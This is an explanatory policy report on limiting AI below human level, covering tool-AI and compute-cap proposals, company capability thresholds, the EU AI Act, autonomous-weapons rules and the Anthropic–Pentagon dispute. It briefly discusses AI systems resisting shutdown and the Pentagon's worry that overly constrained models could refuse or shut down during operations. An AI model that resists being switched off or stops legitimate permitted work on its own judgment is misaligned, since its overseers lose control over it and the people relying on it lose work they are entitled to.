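In one study, general-purpose models diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than physicians did. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the study, which was published in *Science* in October. A system called MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference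 materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

A simulation leaves out much of a doctor's work. Real patients forget things, give vague answers and sometimes get worse while they wait for a test. A generalist with a baffling case would normally call a specialist. Published cases also tend to involve people with unusual conditions, so they are a poor test of how often the system would alarm a healthy person or order a needless biopsy. Only a trial with real patients can show whether better diagnoses lead to better health.

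### Which benefits needed general-purpose models?

| Benefit | Kind of system | Acts without approval? | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer road injuries | Narrow | Yes | Crash rates over 271 million miles |
| Pilots saved from crashes | Narrow | Yes | 12 or 13 pilots |
| Emergency landing | Narrow | Yes | One real landing |
| Protein shapes | Narrow | No | A blind contest |
| New lung drug | Narrow | No | A trial with 71 patients |
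| Better diagnosis | General-purpose | No | Simulated cases |

The best evidence of AI saving lives and preventing injuries is all for narrow systems, partly because their benefits are easier to measure. Crashes are easy to count, for example, but nobody keeps a national record of how often chatbots persuade people to see a doctor. General-purpose models have also produced benefits that narrow ones could not easily have matched, including new mathematics, working software and the discovery of thousands of security flaws.

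The division between single-purpose and general-purpose AI is also becoming less clear. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental driving system that Waymo's researchers built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Self-driving cars may increasingly depend on such models, so banning them could slow progress on the cars too.

Whether a system acts without human approval matters for any plan to stop AI development early. The systems that have saved people on roads and in aircraft had to act by themselves. The F-16's warning systems, which left the decision to the pilot, failed.

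### Proposals to stop short of human-level AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. An agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation but shows the person its answer, the likely consequences and some alternatives. The person can ignore the advice if the goal was badly chosen.

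Karnofsky proposed limiting his tools' autonomy but not their ability, so they could be extremely intelligent. A person can check a route against a map, but may be unable to judge a plan for a new drug or a military campaign from a system that understands the subject far better. Bainbridge found the same problem in factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection in his reply to Karnofsky the same year.

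K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that he expected advanced AI to develop instead as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits and another test the designs. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services, but no single system would need long-term goals of its own. A translation service can be better than every human translator and have no reason to resist being switched off.

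Drexler forecast how AI might develop and argued that a single all-purpose agent is unnecessary. The AI services he described could go far beyond human level, and he did not propose a ceiling. He accepted that people could use these services to build an all-purpose agent anyway.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants a limit on AI development. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines the danger as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. It proposes allowing systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that get stricter as the properties increase, and prohibiting any system that is strong in all three. AlphaFold would remain legal because it is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. So would driverless cars, which are autonomous but do only one job, and Auto GCAS, which a rule allowing only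 advisory tools would exclude.

Aguirre's version therefore fits the evidence on benefits best. It has become harder to carry out since he published it in March 2025, because the leading agents of late 2026 already have all three properties to a considerable degree. Stopping now might mean withdrawing products that people use every day.

He proposes to enforce the limit mainly through computing power. Developers would have to report large amounts of it, and no one could use more than 10^27 operations to train a model or run one at more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster working at the second limit would reach the first in

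10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days. The most advanced chips come from very few factories and fill large, power-hungry buildings, so inspectors would have something to look for.

A fixed cap on computing power would gradually weaken, though. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, developers would need only 1/64 as much. A model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would then take about 1.6 × 10^25, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to stop ability from rising.

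### Would agents replace tools anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools, which only give advice, would lose in the market to agents, which act on their own. One reason is cost and speed. If a trading firm's software only gives advice, a rival whose software trades by itself will act first and pay fewer people. The other is that agents can become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and which problem deserves more computing time.

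Events have mostly supported him. Companies now sell agents for programming and office work. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, adding a person often lowered accuracy when the AI was better at the task. Auto GCAS is an even clearer case of an agent succeeding where tools had failed.

The argument explains why people will want autonomy, but it doesn't show that every agent has to be general, since a narrow agent such as Auto GCAS can provide autonomy too. The pressure towards generality is strongest in work such as research and management, where the next step could be almost anything.

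Even so, someone could get generality by joining narrow tools. One program could take a request, pick the right specialist system, read the result and decide what to do next. Drexler's services would work together in much this way. This coordinating program needs a broad understanding of the world, so it is the natural part to regulate. But existing general-purpose models can already do that job, and people have downloaded many of them. A cap on training would limit how capable future coordinators could be, but would leave these models in use.

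### Competition and liability

A company that stops at limited AI may lose its customers, and a country may fear a rival's army if it does the same. Suppose two states each choose whether to stop or race. Each values a joint stop at 3, a joint race at 1, being the only one to stop at 0, and being the only one to race at 4. Racing is then the better choice for each state, whatever the other does.

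Aguirre's main reply is that winning is worth much less than it seems, because nobody knows how to control the prize. Suppose it is worth only 2. If *p* is the chance that the other state stops, then stopping is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Stopping is better when

3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2.

The numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Leaders have to believe that human-level AI would be dangerous to its owner, and each side needs good evidence that the other has stopped. Inspections of chips and data centers could provide some of that evidence, but they would not help much if a government believes it can control what it builds.

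Aguirre would also change companies' legal liability. The developer of a system that combines all three properties would have to pay for the harm it caused even if nobody could prove carelessness, while makers of safer tools would get some protection from lawsuits. Suppose an agent would earn a company $200 million and a narrower tool $150 million, but the agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company liable for all of it would expect to net only $100 million from the agent and would choose the tool.

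But if the company has only $2 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $20 million and the agent looks like the better business again. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the shortfall, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and armies don't usually pay damages to the other side. Liability is therefore a good way to counter ordinary commercial pressure, but it works poorly against an arms race.

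### The cures people would give up

The strongest moral objection is that a limit would also have victims. About 60 million people die each year. If human-level AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost 6 million lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save as many lives as it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by

6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

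Someone who shares Carlsmith's estimate of a risk above 10% could easily think that a year of extra safety work was worth the lives lost to the delay, but someone who considers the risk negligible could not. A permanent limit is much harder to justify than a delay, because more lives would be lost every year. After a century the total would be 600 million, and the limit would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 percentage points to make up for them.

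Supporters of a limit reply that narrow AI could supply many of the same cures. AlphaFold and rentosertib make that plausible, though Microsoft's results suggest that general-purpose models may be better at tasks that draw on all of medicine. More intelligence also doesn't remove every delay. Insilico's researchers already have their molecule but will still need years to find out whether it helps patients breathe.

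## At what capability level do rules take effect?

All the major sets of rules can apply to AI below human level. AI companies add safeguards when a model becomes good enough at a few dangerous tasks, the European Union regulates mainly according to what people use a system for, and the US military regulates according to which decisions a person must make. The same system can face strict rules under one approach and none under another. For example, a small attack drone that kills without anyone's approval is far below every company's threshold and outside the EU's AI law.

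### Lines drawn by ability

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with such thresholds. In simplified form, the first serious level in each is:

| | Weapons | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | No formal threshold | Greatly speeds up research |
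| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself | Works like a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Helps attackers with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Substantially speeds up AI progress |

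None of these levels requires a model to match humans in general ability. A model that can't count the coffee mugs in a picture could still reach the level set for biology.

A model that crosses a threshold generally gets two kinds of safeguard. One limits what users can do, for example with filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other protects the model from theft, because a thief could remove the filters. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release at its High level, and during development at the next level, Critical. The company has since added a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

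Some models have already crossed these thresholds, or their developers have acted as if they had. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology that July and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High in AI research. Google's Gemini 2.5 models set off early warnings for both weapons and hacking in 2025, meaning they were getting close to the thresholds.

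Early warnings are useful because tests are imprecise. Suppose a threshold is 50% on a test of 100 questions. A model whose true ability is exactly 50% will score below 50 almost half the time, because the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points.

If the company acts at a score of 40, two standard errors lower, it will miss such a model only about 2% of the time, but it will also put safeguards on some models that don't need them. The 2% figure accounts only for chance variation. The error could be larger if the test measures the wrong thing, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested.

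The main weakness of these thresholds is that the companies write them, run most of the tests and can change the rules. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of the thresholds.

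### Lines drawn by use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts most systems by their purpose. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants, grading exams and serving as a safety component in certain machines. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, test for accuracy and let a person oversee the system. They must also make overseers aware of automation bias. The main requirement for chatbots is to disclose that they are machines, and the Act adds no new duties for most other software.

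The rules impose far more duties for a crude program that ranks job applicants than for Stockfish, a chess program no human can beat. That makes sense if the aim is to protect people, because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job.

The Act also sets one threshold based roughly on capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundredth of the cap that Aguirre proposed. Developers of such models have to test them for serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

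Most of the duties for high-risk AI are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in effect since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells recognition software for both farm drones and attack drones must follow the Act for the farm version. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so making the military version more capable would not bring it under the Act.

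Aviation regulators combine use with the division of work between person and machine. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has three levels for machine learning:

- Level 1 software assists a person, for example by pointing out a runway on a screen.
- Level 2 software works with a person as a team and can take some actions under the person's direction.
- Level 3 software decides and acts by itself. EASA divides this level by whether a person can override the software.

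Engineers have to provide stronger evidence when a failure would do more harm. A program that suggests a fuel-saving route needs less evidence than one that lands the plane.

EASA's detailed 2024 guidance covered only the first two levels. Garmin's Autoland would be at Level 3 if it had learned to fly from data, but it follows rules that engineers wrote, so regulators could approve it by older methods. The AI agents in fighter aircraft are outside this system because armed forces approve their own aircraft.

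### Lines drawn by the human role

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires all weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A person does not have to approve each attack. An officer who sends a drone to attack any tank in a marked valley during the next half hour could meet the requirement without seeing a tank.

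The 2023 version also requires that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and let people end an attack, according to a letter from Democratic Senator Gallego (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A later law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and explain why it was needed, according to the legal database AGORA.

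The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense when the 2023 update came out. Horowitz, whose experiments on automation bias appear above, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update. Because the directive is a policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year to keep up with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was September 3. Gallego had warned that a rushed rewrite might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

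Congress has considered a law requiring human supervision of autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, the weapon would have to record why it chose each target, and the Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses. The military's independent testing office would check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

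### What the laws of war ask of an attack

The laws of war already apply to every weapon, however intelligent it is. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out three main duties in an attack. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts the basic principles as binding.

**Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objects, and treating a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Software can learn what a tank looks like, but a person's status often depends on what they are doing. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard his sheep is still a civilian. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is protected even though his uniform has not changed. The law sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so an engineer can't copy a confidence level from it into the code.

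**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Software might count the people near a truck, but the advantage of destroying the truck depends on whether it is taking shells to tonight's battle or furniture to a barracks, and on what the commander plans to do next. There is no agreed way to weigh lives against military advantage. Human commanders disagree about such cases too, and the law requires only that their judgment be reasonable.

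**Precaution** means doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing a method that limits harm to civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts change. A commander can check the target and choose the method before launching a drone, but if the drone has no radio link, only its software can call off the attack after launch.

The longer the drone searches, the more this matters. Suppose a commander has checked that an area contains no civilians, but civilian vehicles enter it at random about once every two hours. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is

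1 − e^(−*t*/2).

The figure is 8% for a ten-minute search and 78% for a three-hour search. A commander's judgment at launch could therefore be sound for a drone that searches for ten minutes but nearly useless for one that searches for three hours.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow these rules better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can risk its own destruction to get a closer look. The argument is a good one for some weapons, but a cheap drone with five minutes of battery left has little time to confirm its target.

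The legal duties fall on the people who plan and launch an attack, so a weapon doesn't have to understand the law to be lawful. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea rarely has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but letting it fire automatically in a town would be much harder to justify.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. In November 2026 its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on such weapons. According to Jurist, the members instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "international instrument". They will decide only after the drafting whether it should be legally binding.

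The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but it left the instrument's legal force open. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

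Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act during the conference, and the ICRC said afterwards that it regretted the result. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the talks called the compromise a "significant step forward".

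His description is generous, because Russia or the United States can still block a binding instrument in 2028. There has been some progress, since the experts were previously asked to draft only elements of an instrument and will now draft the instrument itself. Løvold, who favors legal rules, concludes that supporters will have to seek them elsewhere, as they did with the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and several of Russia's neighbors began leaving the mine treaty in 2025 because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably also have trouble keeping members that feared an attack.

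### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers let the military use their AI models for "any lawful use" (Liang). Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic did not object to such weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best models are not reliable enough to run them. He also said that, to his knowledge, the two limits had never been a barrier to the military's use of Claude, and that the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei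 says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language had made almost no progress on either limit.

The government responded that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a weapon or a tool. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems. The Pentagon also feared that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working during an operation.

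On February 27, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude it from military contracts. Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts disagreed.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim", and ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes the ruling in its headline.

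On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

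The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favored the government, but three cases are few to base a prediction on.

The dispute was mostly about what the military might do later. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known as of April to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's doubts about reliability are reasonable given how unevenly such models perform. The Pentagon's worry is reasonable too, since an army can't rely on software that its maker might switch off during a war. But this worry could also justify simply choosing another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the change.

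Trump's order of June 5 tried to prevent a repeat of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). It also calls for closer work with AI companies that accept the Pentagon's terms (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). Terms that allow "any lawful use" leave the limits to the law, and no US law specifically bans fully autonomous weapons.

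### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to agreement on AI's role in using nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use them. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would have gone further and made it illegal for the US military to let AI decide to launch or detonate one.

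This limit applies regardless of ability, so even a system that outperformed every general would not be allowed to make the decision. But these promises are hard to verify because no other country can inspect the software in a command bunker. They also mostly concern the final decision. Even the Senate draft, Liang notes, left out a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a mistaken warning has only limited control.

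### One drone and one chatbot

Military uses of AI below human level could include an attack drone with no radio link that searches an area for vehicles, and a chatbot that reads intelligence reports and ranks targets for officers to approve.

| | By ability | By use | By human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Below every company threshold | Excluded from the EU Act as military | Covered by Directive 3000.09 if the US military uses it |
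| Chatbot | Covered for biology, and often for hacking, but not for choosing targets | Excluded from the EU Act for purely military use | Not an autonomous weapon, because officers approve each strike |

The drone shows how little a limit on general ability or computing power would do about autonomous weapons. Suppose its recognition network needs 10 billion operations to process an image, and training takes three times as many. Training it on a million images, 100 times each, takes

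3 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^18 operations,

which is about 3 million times below the EU's line for general-purpose models. Directive 3000.09 does cover the drone, but it doesn't bind Russia or Ukraine, where most of the reported strikes by such weapons have happened. If a pilot picks the truck and the same software steers only the last 500 meters, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and generally avoids the senior review.

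The chatbot's developer may have spent months testing whether it gives help with viruses, but those tests don't show whether it confuses a school with a barracks. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will apply if an employer uses it to screen job applicants. If an army uses it to rank 2,000 targets a day, neither the Act nor the directive's special review of autonomous weapons applies, even if each officer has only 14 seconds to object.

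The gap widens if someone connects the two so that the chatbot picks the area and sends the drone. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain, from the first sensor to the strike, as a single weapon system. Reviewers would then have to assess the chatbot's recommendations as well as the drone's aim.
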